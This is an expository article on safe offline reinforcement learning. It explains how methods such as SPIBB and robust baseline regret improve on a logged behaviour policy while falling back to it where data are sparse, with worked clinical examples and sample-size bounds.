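# Safe batch reinforcement learning that falls back to the behaviour policy when uncertain

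## The problem of improving on a logged policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program learns, usually by trial and error, which action to take in each situation to collect as much reward as possible over time. In batch reinforcement learning, often called "offline", the program can't try actions itself and must learn a decision rule solely from a fixed log of someone else's decisions and their results.

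Yin, Wang and Wang argue in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) that most real-life reinforcement learning problems are offline because experiments in the real environment are often unsafe, illegal or costly. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes add in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) that in crop management or clinical tests, years may pass before anyone can judge a treatment, so a bad update can do harm for a long time.

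In most of these settings a decision-maker, such as a team of clinicians or an older program, is already in place, and the log records its decisions. If a hospital's current practice works tolerably well, some assurance that a new rule will not be worse is more useful to it than the theoretically best rule. Safe batch methods with a fallback therefore change the logged behaviour where the log holds enough evidence that the change helps, and keep it everywhere else.

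### States, actions and values

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. A state s describes the current situation, say a patient's blood pressure and current drugs. An action a is an available option, such as raising a dose. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and yields a numerical reward, perhaps 1 when the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts as about 0.60 today, and 1/(1−γ), here 20 steps, is a rough planning horizon.

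A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each state s. The behaviour policy π_b is the rule, or the people, whose decisions produced the log. It is rarely deterministic. For example, two doctors reading the same chart may prescribe different drugs. This variation makes learning possible, because a log in which everyone always chooses the same action in a given state contains no comparisons between actions.

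Two functions measure how good a policy is. The value V(s) is the expected sum of discounted rewards from state s onward when the policy makes every decision. The action value Q(s,a) is the same sum when the first action is a and the policy takes over afterwards. V is therefore the average of Q over the policy's own choices:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

The difference Q(s,a) − V(s) is the advantage of the action. If usual practice gives a patient a 0.70 chance of recovery, and a different antibiotic today, followed by usual practice, gives 0.75, the antibiotic's advantage is 0.05. The performance of a policy, ρ(π), is its value at the start state.

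The learner doesn't know the true transition probabilities and rewards, so it estimates them with averages from the log. The count n(s,a) is the number of times action a occurs in state s. If a ward raised the dose 20 times in some state and the patient stabilised in 15 of those cases, the estimated probability of stabilising is 15/20. These averages form the estimated model. A state-action pair that never occurs has no average, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) fills such gaps with a uniform distribution over next states, only to keep the model well defined.

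The obvious next step is to compute the best policy in the estimated model as though the model were exact, a procedure Laroche and colleagues call Basic RL. It treats an average over four observations as being as reliable as one over four thousand.

### One state, four actions

An example with a single state shows the damage. Suppose the log holds 100 visits to this state, and each visit ends after one decision with success (1) or failure (0). There are then no future rewards to discount, so Q(s,a) is the success rate of action a. We take π_b's probabilities for the four actions to be their shares of the log, which are 0.46, 0.40, 0.04 and 0.10.

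| Action | n(s,a) | Successes | Estimated Q | Estimated advantage over π_b | True Q (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 23 | 0.50 | −0.02 | 0.50 |
| B | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | +0.08 | 0.60 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | +0.23 | 0.30 |
| D | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | −0.32 | 0.20 |
| Behaviour policy | 100 | 52 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.502 |

The greedy rule takes the action with the highest estimate, which is C at 0.75. The last column is for the case where C really succeeds 30% of the time and the other three estimates are exact. The behaviour policy's true value is then 0.46 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.04 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.502, and the greedy rule's is 0.30. Based on the estimates, switching to the greedy rule should raise the success rate by 23 percentage points, but it actually lowers it by 20. Switching to B, which has forty observations, would have raised it by almost 10.

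### Why the highest estimate misleads

An action with a true success rate of 0.30 shows three or more successes in four attempts about 8.4% of the time. The greedy rule makes such errors more likely to matter because it picks the action with the highest observed rate, and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be high partly by chance. If the state offered ten actions like C, each with four attempts and a true rate of 0.30, the chance that at least one would show three or more successes would be about 58%.

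Statisticians call this effect the optimizer's curse, or maximisation bias. The expected maximum of several noisy estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates it with a choice between stopping at once for a reward of 0 and moving on to a state with many actions, whose rewards all come from a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and variance 1. Moving on is worse on average, but a learner may well prefer it because, with so many actions, at least one will look positive by chance. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the estimated maximum is too high for any fixed sample size, even when the estimate for each policy is unbiased.

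A longer log does not necessarily help either. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, proved that the greedy rule can suffer a constant loss even when the log consists overwhelmingly of the best action. Chen and colleagues give a two-action version that is easy to check. The good action has mean reward 1 and the bad one mean 0, both with standard normal noise, and the log contains N − 1 draws of the good action and one of the bad. The single draw of the bad action is 1 or more with probability at least 0.15, and the average of the good action's draws falls below 1 half the time. These events are independent, so the greedy rule loses at least 0.075 on average for every N. The construction is a little artificial, since the count of a rare action in a real log does grow with the log. But it grows slowly, and in a large state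 space some state-action pairs will still have only one or two observations.

In 2019, Laroche and colleagues tested Basic RL on a five-by-five grid with four actions per cell. On average, its policies beat the baseline that had produced the data, but it occasionally learned a catastrophic one, sometimes even from very large datasets. The researchers attribute these failures to state-action pairs that the baseline had tried only once or twice. A second experiment supports this explanation, because Basic RL became safe at 100 trajectories when a uniformly random policy collected the data instead. The failures seem to have come more from uneven coverage than from the amount of data. The grid is a toy problem, but the explanation has held up, and in 2026 Chen and colleagues still use the failure of the greedy choice to motivate their whole treatment of offline learning.

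Longer decision sequences make this problem worse. The estimated value of a state depends on the estimated values of the states that follow it, so an overestimate in one state also inflates the estimates for the states that lead to it. If an earlier decision can lead to the four-action state, the greedy planner will value that decision at 0.75 and steer patients toward a state where they can expect 0.30. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a further hazard for methods that use neural networks, where the maximisation can select an action that was never logged in that state, so no data exist to correct the estimate.

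One response is pessimism, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each action's estimated value before choosing. Rashidinejad and colleagues use the penalty √(log(2k/δ)/(2n)) for a choice among k actions, where n is the action's count and δ is the accepted chance of error. With k = 4 and δ = 0.05, the penalised scores in the example are about 0.26 for A, 0.35 for B, −0.05 for C and −0.30 for D. The rule now correctly picks B. However, a lower bound of 0.35 does not show that B beats a behaviour policy with a logged success rate of 0.52. Pessimism protects against estimates that are high by chance, but deciding whether to depart from the behaviour policy requires a comparison with it.

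### The safe policy improvement criterion

Safe policy improvement builds that comparison into the definition of success. A method satisfies the criterion if the policy π that it returns obeys

P( ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ζ is the performance loss the user will tolerate, and δ is the probability of a larger loss that the user will accept. If ζ = 0.05 in the example, any policy worth at least 0.452 is acceptable, so "always B" passes at 0.60 and "always C" fails at 0.30.

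The probability in the formula can be interpreted in two ways. Laroche and colleagues start from a Bayesian interpretation, in which the log is fixed and the true environment is uncertain. Other methods treat the environment as fixed, so the probability is how often an unlucky log would mislead the algorithm. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses a variant without π_b, in which the user chooses any performance floor and the algorithm returns a policy below it with probability at most δ. Setting the floor at the known performance of current practice restores the comparison with π_b.

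*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the slack ζ allows a method to meet the improvement criterion without improving on π_b. Returning π_b unchanged always meets it, even with ζ = 0 and no data. The criterion therefore serves as a constraint, and the method looks for the best policy it can find among those that satisfy it.

Laroche and colleagues call safety an overloaded term in reinforcement learning, because it also covers such things as the ability to interrupt a system and exploration in hazardous surroundings. The criterion here concerns only the risk that limited data lead the learner to a worse policy. It applies to average performance, so a policy may treat one group of patients worse than before and still pass if it makes up the loss elsewhere. Harms that the reward does not measure are not counted. The criterion is also relative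 to the behaviour policy, so where current practice is bad, an equally bad policy qualifies as safe.

*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) distinguishes a safe algorithm, which proposes a policy below the floor with probability at most δ, from a safe policy, which the user can say with confidence 1 − δ meets the floor. If twenty hospitals each run a safe algorithm with δ = 0.05, one of them may well end up with a policy below its floor without violating the guarantee. Many practical methods are what the paper calls "semi-safe", meaning that their guarantee relies on a convenient but false assumption, such as that an average of reweighted returns follows a normal distribution.

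### Measuring the bad runs

Nobody can verify the criterion from a single log, because it yields only one policy. In a simulator, researchers can generate a dataset, train a policy on it, compute the policy's true performance, and repeat. Laroche and colleagues did this 100,000 times and reported the mean over all runs and the X% conditional value at risk (X%-CVaR), which is the mean performance over the worst X% of runs. They used 1% on the grid, and *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) uses 5%.

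The four-action state shows why the mean alone is not enough to judge safety. Suppose there are 1,000 logs with the same counts, and only C's results vary from log to log. In about 84 of them, C shows at least three successes, so the greedy rule picks it and earns 0.30. In the other 916, the rule picks B and earns 0.60. Its mean is 0.575, above the behaviour policy's 0.502, but its 5%-CVaR is 0.30 because it chose C in each of the worst 50 runs. On the criterion with ζ = 0.05, the greedy rule passes at δ = 0.10 and fails at δ = 0.05. Whether it counts as safe therefore depends on the user's choice of δ, which the mean does not show.

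CVaR here measures performance over the worst training runs. In reinforcement learning it is also often used to measure performance over the worst episodes under one fixed policy. A method with an excellent CVaR over training runs can still return policies that lead to very bad outcomes for some patients, as long as the average patient does well.

### Three levels of fallback

Methods that meet the criterion by falling back on π_b differ in how much they hand back at a time.

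The coarsest choice is to accept or reject the whole policy. The learner trains a candidate on one part of the log and uses another part to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance. If the bound is above the floor, the candidate replaces the current policy; otherwise the current policy stays. Thomas and colleagues take this approach. In the example, a test with enough fresh data would reject "always C" and leave the ward at 0.502. This would be safe, but the ward would also miss the well-supported gain from B, because the test evaluates only the candidate it is given.

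A method can also fall back to the behaviour policy in individual states. Sharma and colleagues let the learned policy act only at decision points, which are states with a well-observed action that looks at least as good as current practice. Elsewhere the policy outputs "defer". Poor evidence in one state then doesn't prevent improvements in another. This requires the existing decision-maker to remain available for the deferred cases.

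The finest level of fallback is a single action within a state. SPIBB, the method of Laroche and colleagues, keeps the old probability of each rarely tried action and redistributes the rest, so the ward in the example would go on using C in 4% of visits while moving other visits to B. To do this, the learner needs the probability that π_b gives each action. A program can supply these probabilities, but a group of doctors usually can't, so the learner has to estimate them from the same log.

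Falling back at a finer level, such as for single actions rather than the whole policy, makes use of more of the useful evidence but requires more from the log or from the people around the system. The levels can also be combined, so a policy that falls back action by action can still be tested as a whole before deployment. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a policy's abstentions to help build a safe improvement over a baseline.

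## Keeping the old probabilities for rarely tried actions

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) is the action-by-action fallback that Laroche and colleagues first circulated in 2017. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) still count it among the most commonly used methods for safe policy improvement. "Bootstrapping" here means that the new policy relies on the old one wherever the log has little data, and does not refer to resampling.

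### The algorithm

The user chooses a count threshold N∧. The algorithm counts n(s,a) for every state-action pair, builds the estimated model, and puts every pair with fewer than N∧ observations into the bootstrapped set. Some papers also include pairs with exactly N∧ observations. The new policy must copy π_b's probabilities for every pair in this set, however good or bad the estimates look. The main version of the method is called Π_b-SPIBB, after Π_b, the set of policies that obey this rule.

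The remaining probability in each state is free to move. Let W(s) be the total probability that π_b gives to the well-observed actions in s, and let Q̂(s,a) be the value of action a under the current policy in the estimated model. The update is then:

```
π′(a|s) = π_b(a|s)   if n(s,a) < N∧
π′(a|s) = W(s)       if a has the highest Q̂(s,a) among the
                     well-observed actions in s
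π′(a|s) = 0          for every other well-observed action
```

With N∧ = 20 in the four-action state, C (4 observations) and D (10) are in the bootstrapped set and keep their behaviour-policy probabilities of 4% and 10%. A and B are well observed, and B has the higher estimate, so it gets their combined 86%. The new policy's true value is 0.86 × 0.60 + 0.04 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.548, compared with 0.502 for the behaviour policy and 0.30 for the greedy rule.

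Π_b-SPIBB uses the same estimate of 0.75 for C that misled the greedy rule. The estimate is too high by chance, but it does little harm here. In the estimated model, the new policy is worth 0.566 and the behaviour policy 0.52, both 0.018 too high. Both policies use C in 4% of visits, so the errors cancel when the policies are compared, and the estimated gain equals the true gain of 0.046.

A single update is not enough when decisions follow one another, because a change in a later state alters the value of earlier choices. Suppose an earlier decision has two well-observed options and we ignore discounting. One option leads to the four-action state, and the other is an operation with a success rate of 0.54. The first evaluation is of π_b, under which the four-action state is worth 0.52, so the update picks the operation. The same update moves A's patients to B in the four-action state. The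 second evaluation therefore values that state at 0.566, and the next update switches the earlier decision to it. This is the right choice, since the state's true value is now 0.548, still above the operation's 0.54. A third round changes nothing, and the algorithm stops.

The whole procedure is a constrained form of policy iteration, the classical method of alternately evaluating a policy and improving it:

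```
Input: log, behaviour policy π_b, threshold N∧, discount factor γ

count n(s,a) for all pairs and build the estimated model
π ← π_b
repeat
    compute Q̂(s,a) for policy π in the estimated model
    for each state s:
        free ← 0
        for each action a:
            if n(s,a) < N∧:  π′(a|s) ← π_b(a|s)
            else:            π′(a|s) ← 0;  free ← free + π_b(a|s)
        if s has a well-observed action:
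            a* ← the well-observed action with the highest Q̂(s,a)
            π′(a*|s) ← free
    stop if π′ = π;  otherwise π ← π′
return π
```

The improvement step takes time proportional to the number of actions in a state, so the method runs about as fast as Basic RL. Laroche and colleagues also derive a version that works without an explicit model and extend it to neural networks as SPIBB-DQN.

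Π_b-SPIBB can change the policy only in states where the log covers at least two actions well. If a state has no well-observed action, the policy there stays equal to π_b. If it has exactly one, W(s) equals that action's old probability, so the policy doesn't change there either.

Engelen and colleagues pool the observations from state-action pairs that the user knows share the same transition probabilities, even if the probabilities themselves are unknown. They give the example of a machine part that fails with the same probability in several configurations. Pooling raises the pairs' counts, which leaves fewer pairs in the bootstrapped set.

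### Convergence and safety

Write M̂ for the estimated model, M* for the true environment and ρ(π, M) for the performance of policy π in model M. Laroche and colleagues prove that the repeated updates converge to a policy π_new with

ρ(π_new, M̂) = max { ρ(π, M̂) : π in Π_b }

In other words, no policy that copies π_b on the bootstrapped set does better in the estimated model. This concerns only the model, which may be wrong. Their second theorem connects the result to the real environment. With probability at least 1 − δ,

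ρ(π_new, M*) ≥ ρ(π_b, M*) − ζ

where

ζ = 4εV_max / (1−γ) − [ ρ(π_new, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂) ]

ε = √( (2/N∧) · log( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) )

V_max is an upper limit on the size of the total discounted reward, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The first term of ζ accounts for error in the model and shrinks as N∧ grows.

The proof starts from a standard statistical bound. If a state-action pair has at least N∧ observations, the absolute differences between its estimated and true next-state probabilities sum to at most ε. The same bound applies to the average rewards, up to scale, and it holds for all well-observed pairs at once with probability 1 − δ. The term 2^|S| appears because the bound has to cover every possible subset of next states.

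This does not yet cover the rare pairs, which the proof handles by grouping actions together. After a policy in Π_b chooses a well-observed action a, it picks only rare actions, with exactly π_b's probabilities, until it next chooses a well-observed one. The proof treats a and the rare actions that follow it as one long action. Since π_b produced the log, every occurrence of a in the log is also a sample of the long action that starts with it. The log therefore contains at least N∧ samples of each long action, and the proof needs no separate estimate for any rare pair.

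An error of ε in the next-state probabilities can change the estimated future value by at most εV_max, and the estimated reward of a long action can be off by up to the same amount. These errors can recur over a planning horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps, so the performance of any policy in Π_b differs between M̂ and M* by at most 2εV_max/(1−γ). Because the behaviour policy is also in Π_b, the comparison between the two policies can be wrong by at most twice this amount, which gives the factor of 4 in the theorem. Laroche and colleagues suspect that a factor of 2 would be enough but have not proved it.

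The term in square brackets is π_new's improvement over π_b in the estimated model. It is never negative, because π_new is the best of a set of candidates that includes π_b. ζ is the allowance minus this improvement. Suppose the allowance is 0.10. If the estimated improvement is 0.04, then ζ = 0.06, and the new policy may be up to 0.06 worse than π_b. If the estimated improvement is 0.13, then ζ = −0.03, and the theorem guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.03.

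The estimated gain depends on the policy that training produces, so a user who wants to fix N∧ beforehand can't count on it. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) therefore sets it to zero when turning the formula into a required number of observations. A higher N∧ reduces the allowance for error, but it also puts more pairs into the bootstrapped set, which limits how large the estimated gain can be.

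The theorem generalises a result from *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016). Their bound for Basic RL depends on the largest model error over all state-action pairs, so one action that the log barely covers can make it too loose to be useful. Laroche and colleagues report that this error bound would equal 2 in all their experiments, which is uninformative because two probability distributions can never differ by more than 2. SPIBB's bound doesn't depend on the least-observed pair, because the user sets the threshold N∧ and the policy can't exploit pairs observed fewer times than that.

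The guarantee still requires values of N∧ far above the 20 in our example. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) found that provably safe methods need huge amounts of data before their bounds become useful. Most users therefore treat N∧ as a setting to tune. The theorem then explains why the method tends to be safe, but it does not guarantee that the particular policy is safe.

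### Allowing rare actions to lose probability

In the four-action state, the new policy from Π_b-SPIBB still uses action D for one patient in ten, even though D succeeded in only 2 of 10 cases. Ten observations are not many, but most clinicians would probably want to drop D.

The variant Π≤b-SPIBB permits this. Scholl and colleagues write both versions as the same optimisation problem. In each state, choose the probabilities π(a|s) that maximise Σₐ Q̂(s,a) π(a|s), subject to one constraint on the rare actions:

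- Π_b-SPIBB requires π(a|s) = π_b(a|s).
- Π≤b-SPIBB requires π(a|s) ≤ π_b(a|s).

To solve the second problem, the algorithm goes through the actions from the highest estimated value to the lowest. It gives each rare action its old probability until it reaches a well-observed action, which gets all the remaining probability. With N∧ = 20, C comes first and gets 4%. B is next and well observed, so it gets the other 96%, and A and D get nothing. The true value is 0.96 × 0.60 + 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.588, close to the 0.60 of always choosing B.

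Raising the threshold to 42 also puts B, which has 40 observations, into the bootstrapped set. A is then the only well-observed action, so Π_b-SPIBB returns the behaviour policy unchanged. Π≤b-SPIBB still gives C its 4% and B its 40%, and A the remaining 56%, including D's former share.

| Method | N∧ | A | B | C | D | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | – | 46% | 40% | 4% | 10% | 0.502 |
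| Π_b-SPIBB | 20 | 0% | 86% | 4% | 10% | 0.548 |
| Π≤b-SPIBB | 20 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 0% | 0.588 |
| Π_b-SPIBB | 42 | 46% | 40% | 4% | 10% | 0.502 |
| Π≤b-SPIBB | 42 | 0.56 × 100 = 56% | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0.532 |

Π≤b-SPIBB does better at both thresholds, but only because D's true success rate is as low as the log suggests. Suppose D really succeeds 60% of the time. Ten cases would then produce two or fewer successes in about 1.2% of logs. The behaviour policy would be worth 0.542, and Π≤b-SPIBB with N∧ = 42 would lower this to 0.532 by moving patients from D to A, whereas Π_b-SPIBB would have kept them on D.

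The safety proof also fails here. A policy that drops D no longer behaves like π_b between its free choices, so the log contains no samples of its long actions. The decision to drop D is based on ten observations of D, and the safety theorem gives no bound for such an estimate. The convergence theorem still holds, but it applies only to the estimated model.

In their 2019 experiments, Laroche and colleagues found Π≤b-SPIBB safer than Π_b-SPIBB, and usually better on average. They suggest this is because a reasonable behaviour policy tends to choose good actions more often than bad ones. An action that is rare in the log is then more likely to be poor, so lowering its probability is usually right. When a uniformly random policy collected the data, rarity did not indicate a poor action, and Π_b-SPIBB performed slightly better. The case for Π≤b-SPIBB therefore depends on how competent the people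 or programs that generated the log were. In 2022, Scholl and colleagues still classed it as a heuristic without a safety theory.

If the ward plans to retrain on the new policy's decisions, Π≤b-SPIBB may remove D from the next log altogether, and nobody would find out if the first ten cases were unlucky. Π_b-SPIBB keeps collecting evidence on D, but this requires treating more patients with it. Whether that is acceptable depends on what D does to them. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* stresses that SPIBB assumes the policy it falls back on is itself safe.

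### The cost of a hard threshold

Both versions treat a pair as either fully trusted or not trusted at all. With the same data, Π_b-SPIBB moves all of A's patients to action B at N∧ = 40, where B counts as well observed, but none at N∧ = 41. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) mainly criticised the method for this all-or-nothing rule and proposed letting the size of the permitted change depend on the uncertainty.

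A better choice of N∧ solves only part of the problem. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) applied the Π_b constraint to Leduc Poker, a small two-player poker game. Its training procedure repeatedly learns new strategies that exploit the opponent's current mix, using a log of games between the current players. In every round, an oracle tried thresholds from 0 to 50 and kept the best, which no real user could do. The constrained learner beat one that trusted the whole log, but it still improved slowly because it had to copy the old strategy wherever the log had little data. Adding targeted exploration to the data collection worked much better. A batch learner can't explore, so when SPIBB changes the policy very little, the log may not contain the comparisons needed to improve it.

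### Knowing what it knows

Laroche and colleagues describe SPIBB as a "knows-what-it-knows" algorithm. The term comes from a framework that Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in *Knows What It Knows* in 2008. A learner in this framework must make accurate predictions but may answer "I don't know" when it can't. The goal is to keep the number of such answers small.

SPIBB similarly separates the state-action pairs it handles itself from those it passes on, treating a pair as known when n(s,a) ≥ N∧. In the original framework, a learner that admits ignorance then receives information and can do better next time. The batch learner gets no new information, so it uses π_b's probabilities for the unknown pairs, and these may be poor. The count is also a crude test of knowledge, because it ignores how variable the outcomes are and how far apart the actions' values lie.

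### Robust baseline regret

SPIBB's other ancestor is the 2016 work of Petrik and colleagues, who attacked the comparison with π_b more directly. They start with a set Ξ of plausible models, which contains every model whose transition probabilities lie within a stated error of the estimates. They then look for the policy with the best worst-case advantage over π_b:

maximise over π: min { ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M) : M in Ξ }

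Robust baseline regret minimisation chooses the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the behaviour policy π_b across a set Ξ of plausible models. π_b is one of the candidates, and its improvement over itself is 0 in every model, so the chosen policy's worst case can't be below 0. If Ξ contains the true environment, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as π_b.

Much of the formula's strength comes from evaluating both policies in the same model. A more conventional test compares the new policy's worst case with the behaviour policy's best case. Petrik and colleagues give an example in which both policies pass through a state with an uncertain outcome, anywhere from −10 to +10, and the new policy gains a certain 1 elsewhere. The new policy's worst case is −9 and the behaviour policy's best case is +10, so the conventional test rejects a certain improvement. No single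 model produces both numbers, and within any one model the new policy is better by 1. The error on action C cancelled in the four-action state for the same reason.

The best policy under this criterion may have to randomise. Another of their examples has two plausible models and two actions. The first action gains 1 over π_b in the first model and 0 in the second, and the second action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees any gain, but choosing each half the time guarantees 0.5. SPIBB's policies are often random too, but only because they copy π_b's probabilities, not to hedge between models.

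The exact problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Even finding the worst model for one fixed policy is NP-hard. That model must give the new policy a low return and π_b a high one, and these requirements conflict wherever the two policies share a transition.

The problem becomes tractable if the transitions under π_b are known exactly, because the behaviour policy's performance is then a constant and only an ordinary worst-case planning problem remains. Petrik and colleagues based an approximate algorithm on this case by assuming that the model has no error on the actions π_b takes. In their 2016 tests on a grid problem and on trading energy with a battery, the algorithm mostly improved on π_b by more than the alternatives did.

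Laroche and colleagues objected in 2019 that the assumption fails for random behaviour policies. If π_b gives every action some probability, as in our ward, the assumed error is zero everywhere and the algorithm becomes Basic RL. In their experiments, the extra safety test it needs to keep its guarantee also failed every time. SPIBB maximises performance in the estimated model instead of searching for the best worst case, and it considers only policies in Π_b, where the theorem limits the possible loss. The resulting policy may not be the best safe one, but it is easy to compute.

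The worst-case formulation, unlike SPIBB, can use a reference policy that did not collect the data. SPIBB's proof requires that π_b produced the log, since otherwise the log would not contain samples of the long actions. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applies the same worst-case difference to any reference policy. Its set of plausible models contains those that fit the log almost as well as the best-fitting one. The safety argument is again that the reference policy scores 0 against itself.

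A row of five cells illustrates this. The logged policy always walks left from the middle, to a reward of 0.1. The reference policy always walks right, to a reward of 1.0, but the log contains no data on that side. Most offline methods would learn to walk left. The worst-case learner has to consider a model in which walking right leads to the larger reward, and it can only match the reference policy in that model by copying it. The objective therefore makes the learner fall back to the reference policy without any count threshold. The guarantee requires that the set of plausible models contains the true environment and that the learner solves the worst-case problem exactly, but the practical version uses neural networks to solve it approximately.

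## How many observations an action needs

SPIBB has one parameter for the user to set, the count threshold N∧. The theory requires millions of observations of each action in each state, but most published experiments set N∧ between 3 and 20.

### The sufficient count

From a theorem in the 2016 work of Petrik and colleagues, Laroche and colleagues derive a count that is high enough if every state-action pair in the log reaches it:

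N∧ = 8V_max² / (ζ²(1−γ)²) · log( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ )

With probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy in the estimated model is then at most ζ worse than the best policy in the real environment, and so at most ζ worse than the behaviour policy π_b.

Their five-by-five grid has 25 states and 4 actions. The only reward is a 1 for reaching the goal, so V_max = 1. With γ = 0.95, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the fraction is 8/(0.01 × 0.0025) = 320,000 and the natural logarithm is 25.6, so each state-action pair needs about 8.2 million observations. With 100 pairs, the dataset needs at least 820 million steps. In practice it would need far more, because π_b doesn't try all actions equally often. An action that π_b takes in 4% of visits, like C in the four-action state, reaches 8.2 million observations only after about 205 million visits to that state.

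Changing one setting at a time shows where the number comes from:

| Change | Observations per pair |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2 million |
| δ from 0.05 to 0.01 | 8.7 million |
| 50 states instead of 25 | 14 million |
| ζ from 0.1 to 0.05 | 33 million |
| γ from 0.95 to 0.975 | 33 million |
| V_max from 1 to 20 | 3.3 billion |

The formula squares ζ because halving the error of an average takes four times the data. An allowance of 0.1 is not strict in the grid experiment, where the baseline earned 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6, since it permits the loss of a quarter of the baseline's performance.

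The factor 1/(1−γ)² reflects the planning horizon. An error in an estimated transition probability can do harm at each of about 20 steps, so the estimates must be 20 times as accurate, which takes 400 times as many observations.

V_max and ζ are in the same units and only their ratio matters, so scoring a recovery as 100 points instead of 1 changes nothing if ζ is also multiplied by 100. But a user who can't rule out a reward at every step has to set V_max to the general limit R_max/(1−γ), where R_max is the largest reward in one step. On the grid, this limit is 20 instead of 1, which is the case shown in the last row of the table.

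The logarithm accounts for the chance that an estimate fails somewhere. Of its total of 25.6, the confidence level contributes 3.0, the number of pairs 5.3, and the term 2^|S| 17.3. Raising the confidence level therefore increases the required number of observations relatively little, while each additional state adds over 220,000 observations to the requirement for every pair.

SPIBB needs good coverage only of the state-action pairs that the policy may change, but its theorem allows for twice as much error because the rewards of its long actions are also estimated. Wienhöft and colleagues solve the theorem for N∧ with the estimated gain set to zero and get the same formula with 32 in place of 8. On the grid, this comes to about 33 million observations for each of those pairs.

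### What a threshold of 20 still does

Laroche and colleagues used thresholds from 5 to 20 in their main 2019 grid experiments and up to 100 in the appendix. The thresholds used in practice have not come closer to the theoretical ones since then. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses N∧ = 7 on one benchmark and N∧ = 3 on three others, including a maze game with 118,000 states. With the other settings as above, the count sufficient for the theoretical guarantee in an environment of that size would be about 26 billion.

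With N∧ = 20 on the grid, SPIBB's theorem bounds the loss at 128, before subtracting the estimated gain, although every policy's return is between 0 and 1. The baseline can lose at most 0.4, and the bound falls below that only at about 2 million observations per state-action pair. The theorem therefore gives no meaningful guarantee at N∧ = 3 or even at N∧ = 1,000,000.

The threshold still filters out the estimates most likely to mislead. Suppose an action succeeds 30% of the time and competes with action B, whose logged success rate is 0.60. The chance that the worse action looks at least as good as B depends heavily on its count:

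| Observations of the worse action | Chance that its logged rate is 0.60 or more |
|---|---|
| 3 | 22% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 4.7% |
| 20 | 0.5% |
| 40 | 0.008% |

Twenty observations are too few to separate success rates of 0.55 and 0.60. The worse action would look at least as good as B in about 41% of logs, but choosing it would lower the success rate by only 0.05. A modest threshold therefore prevents most of the serious errors but allows many of the minor ones. Much of the gap between 20 and 33 million exists because the theorem has to hold in the worst possible environment, where small errors all point the same way and add up over 20 steps.

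The protection also weakens as the environment grows. With 100 independent pairs like the one in the table, each with 20 observations, at least one estimate would reach 0.60 in about 40% of logs. A threshold that works on a small grid may therefore be too low for a larger problem.

In the 2019 grid tests, the worst 1% of runs fell below the baseline only for Π_b-SPIBB with a low threshold (N∧) and 10 trajectories. When a uniformly random policy collected the data, both SPIBB variants had some bad runs at N∧ ≤ 10 with 20 trajectories or fewer. Engelen and colleagues tested five larger environments in 2025. In three of them, some runs ended below the behaviour policy even with N∧ = 200.

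### Fewer outcomes per action

Most of the logarithm comes from the term 2^|S|, which covers the case where an action can lead to any state. Wienhöft and colleagues remove this term by splitting each action's outcome into a chain of yes/no steps.

Suppose a ward raised the dose 20 times in some state. The patient stabilised in 15 cases, stayed the same in 3 and got worse in 2. The usual model estimates the three probabilities together. The transformed model splits the outcome into two yes-or-no steps. The first is whether the patient stabilises, with estimated probability 15/20. If the patient doesn't, the second is whether they stay the same, with estimated probability 3/5. The chance of staying the same is then 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, which equals the original 3/20. The extra steps involve no decision, reward or discounting, so every policy keeps its value. The transformed model appears only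 in the proof, and the user runs SPIBB unchanged.

Every step now has two possible outcomes, so the factor 2^|S| falls to 2² = 4, but the model has more states, up to |S|²|A|. The logarithm becomes log(8|S|²|A|²/δ), which grows very slowly with the number of states.

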